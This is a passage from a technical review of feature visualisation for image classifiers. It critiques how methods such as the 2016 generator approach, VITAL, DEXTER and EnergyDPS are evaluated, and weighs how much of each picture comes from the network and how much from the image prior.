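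The distance between synthetic pictures and training photographs can also reveal copying. Nguyen and colleagues looked for the nearest training photograph in the same class as each synthetic picture, comparing them by pixels and by the features in eight layers of CaffeNet. They found no sign that the method had memorised photographs. Memorisation was a reasonable concern, and one conference reviewer of their paper still listed it as the main uncertainty.

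### Choosing settings by image quality

Nguyen and colleagues chose the penalty weight, the number of steps and the step size by random search, keeping the settings that gave the best images. They justified this on the grounds that the method is meant to produce images that people can interpret. They then presented the quality of the images as the main result. Yosinski and colleagues had similarly kept four of 300 random combinations of settings.

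Choosing the setting with the best score and then reporting that same score inflates the result. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings, each with a true recognition rate of 60%, and scores each on 50 pictures. The standard error of each score is about 7 percentage points, and the best of 20 independent scores will on average be nearly two standard errors too high. The researcher would report about 73% for a setting that is no better than the rest. Scoring the chosen setting on new units would bring the figure back to about 60%.

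Testing on new units does not solve a more serious problem, which is that selecting for good-looking pictures favours settings that keep the image close to what the prior draws well, whether or not the unit needs it. A setting that always completes the animal will be chosen over one that shows only the patch of fur the unit responds to. Its pictures will also be more recognisable on new units, but they may be less faithful to what those units respond to. Researchers who want to use the check as evidence about faithfulness need to choose their settings by some other criterion, or at least report how the unit's value changes along with the picture.

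### Activation and recognisability

Nguyen and colleagues also reported no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its picture was. They state this in one sentence of the main text, without giving a coefficient or the number of pictures.

One reviewer saw a problem with the whole approach. Activation maximisation is meant to explain a unit through the images that activate it most, and the reviewer asked why more recognisable images would give a better understanding of the unit if recognisability has nothing to do with activation. Older methods such as that of Simonyan and colleagues restrict the image less and might well reach higher activations, and the reviewer noted that the paper did not answer this point. The reviewer also cited an auditory neuron in grasshoppers whose preferred sound is nothing like the sounds in the insect's natural environment. The reviewer still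 thought the paper good enough for the conference.

The finding is hard to interpret. If the researchers compared pictures of different units, a correlation was unlikely, because a logit of 20 may be high for one class and ordinary for another. If all the pictures came from the same generator with a high activation, the activations also varied little, which would make a correlation hard to detect. Maximum activation can't be the standard of success either, since noise reaches high values too. For example, *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), which studies a model that predicts brain activity, reports that an optimised image raised the predicted response of the brain's face area about four times as high as a portrait photograph did, but cautions that this does not make the image a face in any everyday sense.

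The objection does hold when recognisability is the only score, because a method can gain recognisability by giving up activation, and a reader who sees only the pictures would not notice. The remedy is to compare methods at equal activation. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* tuned three methods so that each activated 100 randomly chosen features to a similar level, between 15.3 and 16.5 on average. Four people who did not know which method was which then rated from 1 to 4 how clear a concept each set of pictures conveyed. EnergyDPS, the new method, which uses a diffusion model as its prior, averaged 2.92, against 1.92 and 1.95 for the other two. Lower activation can't explain the difference. But these were hidden features without labels, so the raters could judge only whether the pictures were clear. On output units, the same design could also test whether the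 pictures were right.

### VITAL

VITAL, a method Görgün and colleagues presented in 2025, is a good example of current practice because they applied several scores to the same pictures. For an output unit, the method adjusts a noise image until the network's channels respond to it much as they do to 50 random training photographs of the class, rather than maximising the unit's activation.

For each channel, the comparison sorts the generated image's values and matches them by rank to the average sorted values of the photographs. Suppose a channel has the values 5, 1 and 3 at three positions in the image, and the sorted values for the photographs average 0, 2 and 6. The targets for the three positions are then 6, 0 and 2, and the mean squared error is 1. The loss adds up these errors over channels and layers, plus small penalties on total variation and large pixel values. Because the sorting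 ignores position, the image can have its own layout. An image full of repeated pepper fragments gets a large error because it has many more high values than a photograph does.

Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with four methods:

- Fourier, the approach of *Feature Visualization*, raises the unit's value by adjusting the image's frequencies instead of its pixels.
- MACO also works with frequencies, but fixes how strong each one is to match typical photographs and adjusts only their phase, meaning how the waves line up. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses it on hidden units.
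- DeepInversion raises the class logit while keeping feature statistics close to those of real images. It produces images in batches and does not handle hidden units.
- Plug-in inversion (PII) relies on random changes to the image during the search.

They made pictures from three random starts for every ImageNet class. For three of the five networks, the table gives the percentages that the network under study ("own") and CLIP assigned to the target class.

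| Method | ResNet50, own | ResNet50, CLIP | ConvNeXt, own | ConvNeXt, CLIP | ViT-L-32, own | ViT-L-32, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3 | 6.7 | 60.1 | 2.8 | 17.0 | 10.3 |
| MACO | 29.4 | 12.9 | 66.1 | 7.2 | 24.9 | 17.5 |
| DeepInversion | 100.0 | 29.9 | – | – | – | – |
| PII | 100.0 | 17.5 | 100.0 | 2.0 | 100.0 | 38.5 |
| VITAL | 99.9 | 66.6 | 99.97 | 63.5 | 89.6 | 56.0 |
| Photographs | – | 69.1 | – | 65.7 | – | 65.8 |

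The PII result for ConvNeXt shows the circularity most clearly, because the network assigned every picture to its target class while CLIP did so for only one in fifty. On ViT-L-32, PII scored higher than VITAL by the network's own classification but much lower by CLIP's. The low "own" scores for MACO and Fourier are more surprising, as both methods maximise the target logit. ResNet50's top two classes for one MACO picture of "Maltese dog" were "silky terrier" and "coral reef", in that order, so the search had apparently raised other logits as well.

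FID ranks the methods differently. On ResNet50, DeepInversion had a better FID than VITAL (35.8 against 58.8) but less than half of VITAL's CLIP score. On DenseNet121, DeepInversion's images were slightly closer to photographs when FID was computed with DenseNet121 features, but VITAL's were closer when it was computed with ResNet50 features. FID is also close to what VITAL optimises, since VITAL works by matching feature distributions.

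VITAL's CLIP scores are nearly as high as those of photographs, but there is a reason to give them less weight in the output-unit check. VITAL's standard loss for output units has no term for the unit's own value. The class enters only through the choice of 50 photographs, so replacing the weights of the last layer would leave the pictures unchanged. A high score for the pepper unit, for example, shows that VITAL can turn the features of 50 pepper photographs into a recognisable pepper, but not that it can discover from the network that the unit is for peppers.

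An experiment in the supplement to *VITAL* supports this reading. The researchers added 5, 10 and then 20 photographs of other classes to the reference set. The CLIP score fell from 66.6% to 61.0%, 56.2% and 47.3%, although the unit was the same. ResNet50's own score stayed above 99.8%, another sign that it is not very sensitive.

VITAL also has a version that uses the output unit. It weights each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much the activation contributes to the class score. For "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the weighted picture showed only the cap and the spore colour, not the stem. Görgün and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between human interpretability and faithfulness to the network's reasoning. If they are right, a naming test would tend to penalise the more faithful picture.

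The human study had 58 participants and three parts. In one, participants rated how well a picture fitted a given class name, and the researchers acknowledge that the label gives the answer away. In another, they compared pictures of hidden units with image patches that activate those units. In the hardest part, they named pictures of output units without any label, and each person saw only one method's picture for a given class. A language model then measured how close each name was to the true one. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 above that of MACO and DeepInversion, and at the 5% quantile it scored about 0.5, against 0.25 for the other two. Each person named only nine pictures, so the result is based on few classes, but it agrees with CLIP's ranking.

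In a separate test, 42 people chose from fixed options, and the results separated the methods much less clearly. For output units, VITAL and DeepInversion scored 100%, MACO 92.9% and Fourier 90.5%. These percentages correspond to 42, 42, 39 and 38 correct answers out of 42, so VITAL beat MACO by three answers. The test covered only four output units. MACO scored 92.9% here but 12.9% with CLIP, which had 1,000 classes to choose from, so the format of a test can change the score a great deal.

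For hidden units, VITAL takes its references from the image patches that most activate the unit and weights activations by relevance. Hidden units have no class to score against, so the researchers measured whether the pictures activate the unit. For 90 units of ResNet50, they compared the pictures with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random picture activates the unit more than a random one of those photographs. It was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for Fourier and 0.26 for MACO. Fourier and MACO maximise activation, yet their pictures usually activated the unit less than the top photographs did, which suggests that the methods' constraints reduced activation considerably. In the option test, people scored 95.2% on nine hidden units with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with Fourier.

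Settings may account for part of VITAL's lead. The VITAL paper uses different layer weights for different networks, such as 100 for the last block of DenseNet121 and 0.1 for that of ViT-L-32. It runs DeepInversion and MACO with settings adapted from the original code or recommendations. This difference is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one in CLIP scores.

### Newer methods and the check

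Much recent work aims at hidden units from the start. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, say that earlier work concentrated on output units, and they extend the search to intermediate layers of both convolutional networks and vision transformers. *DEXTER* maximises the raw value of a hidden unit but the log-softmax of an output unit. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualises features inside diffusion models, which have no class outputs to test on. Its search starts from an image that the researchers have already steered towards the feature, so a recognisable result may come partly from that starting image.

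Researchers could not run the check in its usual form on EnergyDPS either, because they tested the method on DINOv3, a model trained without labels, which has no output units with known classes. For a different purpose, Colin and colleagues trained a linear ImageNet classifier on top of DINOv3 and similar models while keeping those models fixed. Each of the classifier's outputs has a known class, so researchers could score EnergyDPS on them before applying it to the features underneath.

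## Whether the picture comes from the unit or from the image prior

A method can score well on output units simply because its image prior produces good pictures. Suppose a generator could produce only 1,000 images, a textbook example of each ImageNet class. To visualise a unit, the search would try all 1,000 and keep the one that gives the unit its highest value. For the "bell pepper" unit, this would almost certainly be the picture of a pepper. People and CLIP would both name nearly every picture correctly.

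The units might still rely on texture or background alone. *DEXTER* describes a robust ResNet-50 in which annotators had examined the five most active features behind the class "dog sled". They labelled all five as spurious, meaning that they reflect things that happen to accompany the object, and none included a sled. A textbook generator would draw the sled anyway, because it has no picture of the surroundings without one.

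In this case, the network only determines which of 1,000 pictures the search returns, which is about ten bits of information. The generator supplies every shape and colour. Any classifier that ranks the right picture first for each unit would pass the output-unit check, so a pass would only confirm labels researchers already had.

Real generators are much less limited than this, but any prior that makes a picture readable also adds something to it. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) argues that people can interpret these pictures intuitively only because the prior expresses the network's internal stages in terms of natural images.

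### What the prior and the network each contribute

The probabilistic reading of activation maximisation, which *Plug & Play Generative Networks* introduced, makes the problem precise. It factors the joint probability of an image x and a class y:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

For a fixed class y, the probability of each image x is proportional to p(x)p(y|x), where the prior supplies p(x) and the network supplies p(y|x). If two images have the same p(y|x), the prior alone determines which is more likely to appear. Suppose that CaffeNet gives "bell pepper" the same probability whether or not the pepper has a stem, and that peppers with stems are ten times as common under the prior. Ten out of eleven pictures will have a stem, and a reader may conclude that the unit detects stems.

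The prior can also outweigh a difference in the network's outputs. Suppose the network gives a patch of shiny green skin a "bell pepper" probability of 0.9 and a whole pepper 0.6, but the whole pepper is 100 times as likely under the prior. The product of the prior and the class probability then favours the whole pepper by 100 × 0.6 / 0.9, or about 67 to 1. In the textbook case, p(x) is 1/1,000 for each of the generator's images and zero for all others, so no value of p(y|x) could produce an image from outside the set.

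In the 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues write the search with a separate step size for each factor:

x_{t+1} = x_t + ε₁ ∂log p(y|x_t)/∂x_t + ε₂ ∂log p(x_t)/∂x_t + noise

The ε₁ term moves the image towards the class, the ε₂ term moves it towards generic realistic images, and the noise makes the results more varied. A search without a prior has ε₂ = 0. The generator-based method of 2016 applies the same rule to the generator's code, with both step sizes set to 1 and no noise. The finished picture shows only the combined effect of the ε₁ and ε₂ terms, and the survey lists telling their contributions apart as an open problem.

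A more accurate prior would not help. If p(x) matched the real distribution of photographs and the classifier never made a mistake, the product would give the distribution of real pepper photographs. The pictures would then be the same whether the network recognised peppers by their skin or by their shape. To find out where a feature comes from, researchers have to change either the network or the prior and hold the other fixed.

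### Altered training images

Nguyen and colleagues ran such a control in 2016. They kept their generator as it was and trained three new networks with CaffeNet's architecture, each on 2,000 classes. In every network, 1,000 of the classes were the normal ImageNet classes and the other 1,000 were altered versions of them:

- For the first network, the researchers cut each photograph into quarters and put the quarters back together in random order.
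- For the second, they changed the order of the colour channels from red-green-blue to blue-red-green. This turns a red pepper green, a green pepper blue and a blue sky red.
- For the third, they blurred each photograph with a Gaussian blur of radius 3.

They then made pictures for both groups of output units. Pictures for the normal units often showed whole objects with realistic colours and sharp detail. Pictures for the altered units showed cut-up objects in the first network, showed swapped colours in the second, and often lacked sharp texture in the third. The generator had been trained only on normal photographs, so these alterations could not have come from the generator alone.

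This rules out anything like the textbook generator, which could not draw a blue pepper for any unit. Searches that raised two output units at once are further evidence that the 2016 generator has a wide range. One search combined "gazelle" with "brambling", a kind of finch, and produced a brambling with a gazelle's horns. Others produced a brambling under water and a yellow spider monkey.

The colour swap is the most convincing of the three alterations, because no ordinary failure would exchange the colours consistently. Blur is the weakest evidence, because a search that works badly also produces it, and the same generator gave blurry pictures for networks early in training. A cut-up object is only somewhat better evidence than blur, because activation maximisation commonly scatters parts anyway.

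Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the prior is not the only source of these properties, and the experiment supports that. They go further and argue that the whole objects in their pictures count against earlier work, which suggested that networks trained with labels often learn only the parts that distinguish a class and ignore an object's overall structure. They cite the altered-image experiment as evidence that the structure does not come from the prior.

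The way the networks were trained makes this second claim harder to accept. The first network had to tell normal peppers from cut-up peppers, which differ mainly in how their parts are arranged, so training rewarded its units for using the overall structure. Ordinary CaffeNet has no cut-up classes, so a unit that responds to shiny skin anywhere in the image may do well enough. The experiment shows that the pictures change when the arrangement matters to the task, but not that the whole pepper in an ordinary CaffeNet picture comes from CaffeNet.

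The researchers' comparison of generators suggests that some of the picture does not come from the unit. For the same output units, codes for convolutional layers produced repeated fragments instead of coherent objects, so the coherence must depend at least partly on the generator. The search with convolutional codes may have been too difficult to reach a coherent object that would have activated the units more. But the fragments still show that the method does not recover whole objects from the network alone.

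The results also depend on the researchers' judging the pictures by eye. A stricter test would show people the normal and altered pictures for the same class, without labels, and ask which is which. Random guessing would be right half the time, and people's scores would show how reliably they can detect each alteration.

In the 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the colour result could help detect a bug that swaps the colour channels of every image before it reaches the network. Accuracy scores and attribution maps might not reveal such a bug, but swapped colours in the pictures could. However, a network with this bug would have been trained only on swapped images, so its training would not have rewarded telling normal colours from swapped ones. Its pictures might therefore show the swap less clearly than those of the 2,000-class network.

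### Splitting a class into canonical and other images

Some of the 2016 pictures, such as the patches of dog fur and the partial school buses, were less tidy than a generator of textbook images would produce. Nguyen and colleagues asked whether the method was failing or these units had learned from similar photographs.

They chose five classes with such pictures: school bus, cup, Irish terrier, tabby cat and hartebeest. From each class they moved the canonical images, those showing the whole object in a typical view, into a new class. They used data augmentation, which makes altered copies of existing photographs, to bring all ten classes up to about 1,300 images, the same as the others. Then they trained a network on all 1,005 classes and visualised the output units for those ten with the same generator.

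The units for canonical images produced canonical pictures, such as a complete bus with wheels and windows or a terrier standing on its feet. The units for the remaining images produced pictures much like the earlier ones. This control tests whether the generator completes an object regardless of the unit, and for these five classes it did not. The generator did not have to draw anything unnatural, because both kinds of image are ordinary photographs.

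The researchers also reported how many of the original training photographs in each class were canonical, and compared the five classes with five others whose pictures had often been canonical from the start.

| Pictures usually not canonical | Canonical photographs | Pictures often canonical | Canonical photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 2% | Joystick | 19% |
| Tabby cat | 3% | Lipstick | 29% |
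| Irish terrier | 4% | Table lamp | 31% |
| Hartebeest | 6% | Beacon | 39% |
| Cup | 18% | Brambling | 49% |

The shares of canonical photographs fit the explanation that varied photographs lead to untidy pictures, except for cup and joystick. Their shares differ by only one percentage point, but their pictures fell into different groups. The share of canonical photographs is therefore probably not the only factor. For example, the non-canonical photographs of joysticks may resemble one another more than those of cups do.

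A weakness of the experiment is that the canonical school bus class contained only about 26 distinct photographs (2% of 1,300), each in about 50 versions. A network can learn details of so few photographs that have nothing to do with a canonical view. As in the altered-image experiment, training also rewarded the network for telling apart the two halves of each original class. The result does show that the generator can produce either a whole bus or part of one, depending on the unit. For an ordinary class in which whole and partial views are about equally common, the prior could still influence which one appears.

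### Networks that do not match the generator

All of these controls used the architecture of CaffeNet, and the generator was trained to produce images from CaffeNet's features. Pictures for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 were worse, although these networks are more accurate. The correct class is among their top five predictions for 88.9% and 93.3% of images, respectively, compared with roughly 80% for CaffeNet.

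The drop in picture quality is evidence against a pure prior effect, because if the generator supplied everything in the picture, quality should have stayed the same for every network that ranks the classes correctly. But the drop also means that the good CaffeNet pictures depended partly on the match between network and generator, and that a researcher cannot use picture quality to compare what two networks have learned.

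Nguyen and colleagues suggest that image quality may fall the more a network's architecture differs from CaffeNet's, or that the greater depth of the other networks may weaken the gradient that the search follows. Their experiment does not separate these explanations. Training a generator on ResNet-50's own features would help to decide between them, because a matched generator should fix the first problem but not necessarily the second. Nguyen's team thought that training a new generator for every network would take too many resources.

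If the match between the generator and the network matters, a shared architecture seems to be enough, even when the individual weights differ. Each number in the generator's code corresponds to one of CaffeNet's fc6 units, so a search on CaffeNet almost sets those units directly. The generator also worked well for the altered-image networks and the network trained on scenes, which had their own weights and so lacked this correspondence. These results don't show how the colour-swap control would turn out on a ResNet-50, where the generator might fail to draw the alteration even if the unit responds to it.

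### Randomising the network's weights

The researcher can also vary the network by replacing its trained weights with random values and running the method again. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) explains that if an explanation depends on what the model learned, it should degrade as the weights become random. That paper randomises all the weights at once. The cascading version of the test starts at the output layer and works down, randomising one more layer at each step.

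Researchers developed the test for attribution maps, and some methods do badly on it. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that maps from a method called LRP still showed the outline of a bird with several blocks of layers randomised. In another example, a map made by multiplying each gradient by the pixel value still showed the shape of the digit 3 when it should have disappeared. The multiplication puts the digit into the map, whatever the network has learned. An image prior could similarly add content to a feature visualisation.

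*Feature Accentuation* (2024) applies the cascading test to a form of feature visualisation. Its search starts from a photograph x₀ and maximises

a(x) − λ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖

where f gives the values in an early layer of the network and λ sets how strongly the penalty keeps the image close to the photograph. The researchers started from a photograph of a junco, a small bird, and targeted the four logits that were highest for it, all of them bird classes. With trained weights, the picture moved towards each target bird. As they randomised layers, it moved towards seemingly random targets instead, and with still more random layers it stopped changing at all.

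The pictures clearly depend on the trained weights, but the last stage is ambiguous because λ was 0.1 throughout. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers find that the useful range of λ varies little between images but a lot between networks. A randomised network is in effect a different network, so 0.1 may have been too large for it. If so, the penalty stopped the picture from changing, and a smaller λ might have produced visible changes. The test also covers only one photograph and four classes.

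Even a clean result would not show where a picture's details come from, because the textbook generator would pass this test. With random weights, the search for the "bell pepper" unit might return the volcano out of the 1,000 pictures. The picture would have changed, as the test requires, but every detail in both pictures would have come from the generator. Randomisation can detect that a method does not use the network, or part of it, as VITAL's standard version does not use the last layer, but not that a method adds detail to what the network supplies.

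The test would be more useful with two scores, one for whether the picture shows the right class and one for how natural it looks. If random weights remove the class but leave pictures that look just as natural, the natural look comes from the prior. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) gives some reason to expect this. As its title indicates, it reports that deep visualisation is possible with untrained networks, at least for reconstructing an image from the values inside a network.

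Copies of CaffeNet saved during training provide some indirect evidence for the generator-based method. Nguyen and colleagues found that the pictures made from these copies became clearer over roughly the first 200,000 steps, as the network's accuracy improved, so the generator does not produce sharp pictures regardless of the network's weights.

### Diffusion priors

Many recent methods take their prior from a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in small steps. A stronger model may come closer to the textbook generator. Stable Diffusion, for instance, can draw a typical tiger from the word "tiger" without any information from the classifier.

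A useful baseline is therefore how well such a model does without a search, which *DEXTER* measures for 30 ImageNet classes. The classifier relies on core features, which belong to the object, in 15 of these classes and on spurious features in the other 15. *DEXTER* generated 100 images per class and scored how often they activated that class. For the core classes, the average score was 86.4 with only the class name as a prompt and 87.9 with the prompts the search found. A high activation and a recognisable object are thus almost no evidence that the search learned anything from the unit in these core classes.

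For the spurious classes, the averages were 43.1 with the class name and 63.0 with the search. A textbook picture should be least adequate for these classes, so the search's higher average makes sense. But scores varied widely between classes, with standard deviations of 38.9 and 31.2. If we treat the two sets of scores as independent, the 20-point difference is only about one and a half standard errors. *DiG-IN* (2023), which also uses Stable Diffusion, similarly reports that optimised images strongly activated specialised hidden units, while images from a default prompt did not.

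*DEXTER* also has the closest counterpart to the 2016 controls. The researchers trained two classifiers to distinguish people in their twenties from people in their fifties. They trained one on a balanced set of faces and the other on a set with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. For each class, they generated 50 images with the same diffusion model and had a language model write a report on the classifier's biases from captions of those images. They compared each report with one written in the same way from the training photographs. The biased classifier's reports scored 0.92 and 0.91 for text similarity, and the balanced classifier's scored 0.85 and 0.91.

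These scores are high, but any two reports about young and old faces will have a lot in common. It would be more informative to compare the biased classifier's report with the balanced photographs. If that similarity were also about 0.9, the score would be little evidence that the images had picked up the bias. People also rated the reports as good, but they knew about the biases in the data beforehand. The alteration is also easy for the prior, since Stable Diffusion can draw men and women of any age. This makes it a weaker test than asking for a face with swapped colours.

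The researchers also started the search from a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger", and it still recovered the features of the right class. This shows that the starting prompt does not determine the result, but it doesn't test the prior, because a textbook generator would also end up at the tiger. A similar test would be useful for the starting image in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*. Steering that image towards a feature other than the target would show how much of the final picture the search contributes.

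*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* changes the prior while keeping the network fixed. Its method, EnergyDPS, draws images with probability proportional to p(x) exp(β s(x)), where s(x) is the value of a hidden feature and β sets the feature's weight relative to the prior. The researchers replaced their ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. Of two automatic measures of image quality, QualiCLIP fell from 0.58 to 0.48 and NRQM barely changed (6.78 to 6.74). The researchers conclude that a narrow prior can distort the result and that pictures should be interpreted relative to the prior.

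Neither measure shows whether the two priors led to the same interpretation, which is the more important comparison. A heart shape that appears with both priors probably comes from the feature, but an eye that appears only with the face model probably does not.

The researchers also measured how far the pictures move away from the prior as β increases. For one feature, they compared 2,000 guided images with 2,000 unguided ones using KID, a measure similar to FID. The distance was 29.7 at an average activation of 6.2 and 64.7 at 16.2, versus 0.32 between two unguided sets. EnergyDPS therefore does more than reproduce its prior. But any departure from ordinary images would increase the distance, even a distortion that reveals nothing about the feature.

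In another experiment, they added a second objective that rewarded images for matching a text description of a great white shark. The hidden feature's activation stayed between about 16 and 18, but the content of the images changed greatly as they matched the text better. Very different images can therefore activate a feature about equally strongly, and without the added text, the prior largely determines which of them appears. The researchers accept that a natural-image prior may favour plausible images and miss unnatural patterns that are important to the model.

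Researchers could test this limitation directly with colour-swapped classes, without training a whole network. They could train a linear classifier on DINOv3's features using normal and colour-swapped versions of each class, provided that those features still distinguish the colours. They could then check whether EnergyDPS generates an image of a blue pepper for the unit trained on blue peppers.

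## Whether a recognisable picture shows how the network treats real images

Even if everything in a picture comes from the unit rather than the image prior, the picture may raise the unit's value in a way that photographs do not. For example, a "bell pepper" logit could rise because hidden units detect shiny skin and a stem, or because other hidden units detect a pattern that no photograph contains. The picture could look like a pepper and still mislead people about how the network recognises real ones.

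In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested for this with the output units of Inception-V1, the ImageNet classifier also known as GoogLeNet. They chose output units because each unit's class determines which photographs to compare with its picture.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

For the class "bell pepper", the test works as follows:

1. Make several pictures for the output unit.
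2. Run these pictures, photographs of peppers and photographs of other classes through the network, and record every value in every layer.
3. In each layer, correlate the values for a picture with those for a pepper photograph. Do the same for two pepper photographs, and for a pepper photograph and one from another class.
4. Average the correlations of each kind, then rescale them so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and two of different classes score 0.

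The researchers used Spearman correlation, which depends on the order of the values, not their size. If four units have the values 0, 2, 5 and 9 for a photograph and 1, 10, 40 and 300 for a picture, the correlation is 1 because the order is the same. The correlation therefore doesn't fall just because a picture activates the units much more strongly than a photograph does.

The rescaling is necessary because even photographs of unrelated things have something in common, such as a blue sky. Suppose that in one layer the average correlation is 0.50 for two pepper photographs, 0.20 for photographs of different classes, and 0.23 for a picture and a pepper photograph. The picture's score is then

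(0.23 − 0.20) / (0.50 − 0.20) = 0.10

In this layer, the picture resembles a pepper photograph hardly more than a photograph of a pizza does.

For Inception-V1, scores stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Pearson correlation and cosine similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the pictures do not explain how the network processes natural images. They add that the rise in later layers does not prove the network reached those activations in the same way for both kinds of image. Some rise is also expected, because the search made the target logit high and the last layers feed directly into it.

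The sample was small because the researchers estimated that comparing all the validation photographs would take about 1,800 years. Inception-V1 has 138 layers and sub-layers, the largest with 802,816 values. They drew ten classes at random, made ten pictures for each, and left out photographs that the network misclassified. For the Spearman scores they used every fifth pair of picture and photograph, or at most 100 pairs per class. Using only some of the pairs probably made little difference, because they also ran cosine similarity, which is quicker to compute, on all pairs. Testing only ten of the 1,000 classes is a more serious limit. The published curves average over the classes, so they do not show whether some pictures did much better than others.

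### How to interpret a low score

Low scores in the earliest layers are a minor concern. Those layers respond to edges and colours, and a pencil drawing of a pepper would share few of these with a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in these low-level features. Matching photographs in the early layers is also not enough to produce a picture of the class. When Görgün and colleagues made VITAL match photographs only in the early blocks of ResNet50, the pictures showed mainly colours and textures. Shapes appeared as the researchers matched deeper blocks.

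Low scores in the middle layers matter more. Scores stay low well beyond the layers that respond to edges and textures, and Geirhos and colleagues argue that a good picture should at least resemble photographs in layers that respond to parts of objects. If the network recognises peppers by their stems, a picture that explains this should activate the stem detectors. The argument is sound, but the score measures something slightly different from whether those detectors respond.

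The score depends on position. The largest layer has 802,816 values (64 channels of 112 by 112 positions), and the correlation compares them position by position. If a stem is at the top of a photograph and at the left of a generated picture, the same detector responds to both, but the difference in position lowers the correlation. Photographs of the same class have this problem too, and the rescaling partly corrects for it. But photographers tend to put the object in the middle, while activation maximisation often scatters its parts over the whole frame. Averaging each channel over all positions before computing the correlation would show whether the right detectors respond anywhere in the image.

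The correlation also gives every unit in a layer equal weight, including units with no effect on the "bell pepper" logit. Many pepper photographs contain a kitchen counter or a market stall. A picture of a pepper alone would score lower for lacking these, even if they had no effect on the logit. A fairer score would weight each hidden unit by how much it contributes to the logit.

Rescaling can also magnify small errors. In some layers, two pepper photographs may be only slightly more alike than a pepper and a pizza. The researchers left out the few layers where these two baselines differed by less than 0.01, but where they differed by 0.02, an error of 0.01 in the picture's correlation would still change its score by 0.5. Random errors are unlikely to keep the scores near 0 across so many layers, but they may make the score for any single layer unreliable.

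An anonymous reviewer asked whether the pictures failed only because they were so unlike the training photographs. To test this, the researchers recomputed the two baselines with photographs from other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard models are roughly 10–15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects outside the ImageNet classes. In all but the last few layers, photographs of the same class within each collection were still much more alike than the pictures and the ImageNet photographs were. The researchers conclude that an ordinary shift in the data cannot explain the low scores, unless the pictures are much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

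This control answers only part of the reviewer's question. It compares unusual photographs with one another, whereas the main test compares an unusual image with ordinary photographs. The NINCO images are also photographs, so they have the shading and fine texture that a synthetic picture may lack. Comparing drawings or paintings of peppers with photographs of peppers would be more informative. If a drawing that the network classified correctly also scored near 0 in the middle layers, a low score would be much weaker evidence against feature visualisation.

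Unlike a correlation, an intervention would directly test whether the network uses the same hidden units for photographs and for the picture. Researchers could find the middle-layer channels that contribute most to the "bell pepper" logit for photographs, set them to zero, and measure how far the logit falls in each case. If the picture's logit hardly fell, the picture would have to rely on other channels.

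The results also cover only one network and one visualisation method, the one from *Feature Visualization*. Görgün and colleagues tested this method on ResNet50 under the name Fourier, and CLIP recognised few of the pictures. Recognition rates for Inception-V1 may differ, but Geirhos and colleagues did not select pictures that people could recognise. Their result therefore shows that the network can process pictures from a standard method very differently from photographs, but not whether this difference is smaller for more recognisable pictures. Researchers could test this by scoring the same pictures for both recognisability and similarity to photographs inside the network, then checking whether the two scores rise together.

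Geirhos and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new method run their test on it. In the meantime, they advise using feature visualisation to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis, and always looking at dataset images as well.

### Pictures that stay closer to photographs

*Feature Accentuation* applies a similar test to its own method, which starts from a photograph and penalises changes to the values in an early layer. It measures similarity by Pearson correlation, averaged over all layers. Standard visualisations again did badly, but pictures made with the new method were on average more similar to photographs of the class than those photographs were to one another. The researchers call these pictures "supernatural images".

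A good prototype should score above 1, although *Don't trust your eyes* treats the similarity between photographs as an upper limit. Suppose the activations for each photograph consist of a pattern common to the whole class plus an equal amount of independent variation. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.50. The common pattern has a higher correlation with each photograph, √0.50 or 0.71, because only the photograph contains independent variation. With a different-class baseline of 0.20, the prototype would score (0.71 − 0.20) / 0.30, or 1.7, so a visualisation that scores 1 may still have room for improvement.

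This result depended on the penalty. Without it, the search moved away from natural images towards something like an ordinary visualisation, even though it started from a photograph. With a very strong penalty, similarity was excellent in the early layers but fell in the later ones. A moderate penalty gave the best balance. A picture could score well without staying close to its starting photograph, because its activations could also resemble those for other photographs of the class.

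But much of the method's score comes from its starting photograph and its penalty. An unchanged photograph of a pepper would score about 1 without showing which of its features the unit uses. The score is useful only alongside measures of what the search changed and how much the unit's value rose. *Feature Accentuation* also acknowledges that a picture may need to depart from its starting photograph to reveal a spurious feature, which the penalty could prevent.

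Görgün and colleagues did not run the test of Geirhos and colleagues on VITAL, and the result is hard to predict. VITAL might also do well, since it makes activations in several layers match those for photographs of the class, but it ignores the position of each value, which the test takes into account. They did plot pictures of five dog breeds on a t-SNE map of ResNet50's second-to-last layer. The VITAL pictures fell in the middle of the photographs of the right breed, while the Fourier pictures all landed on one point away from any photographs.

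VITAL's success on this map follows almost directly from its loss. The second-to-last layer of ResNet50 averages each channel of the last block over all positions. VITAL matches the full set of values in those channels to the average for the reference photographs, so it also matches each channel's average. A picture that matches well therefore has to fall near the centre of its class.

The DeepInversion pictures also fell among the photographs of the right breed, but the researchers found it hard to recognise a dog in them. Activations in late layers can therefore resemble those for photographs even when people find the picture hard to recognise. This fits the findings on Inception-V1, where similarity rose only towards the end of the network.

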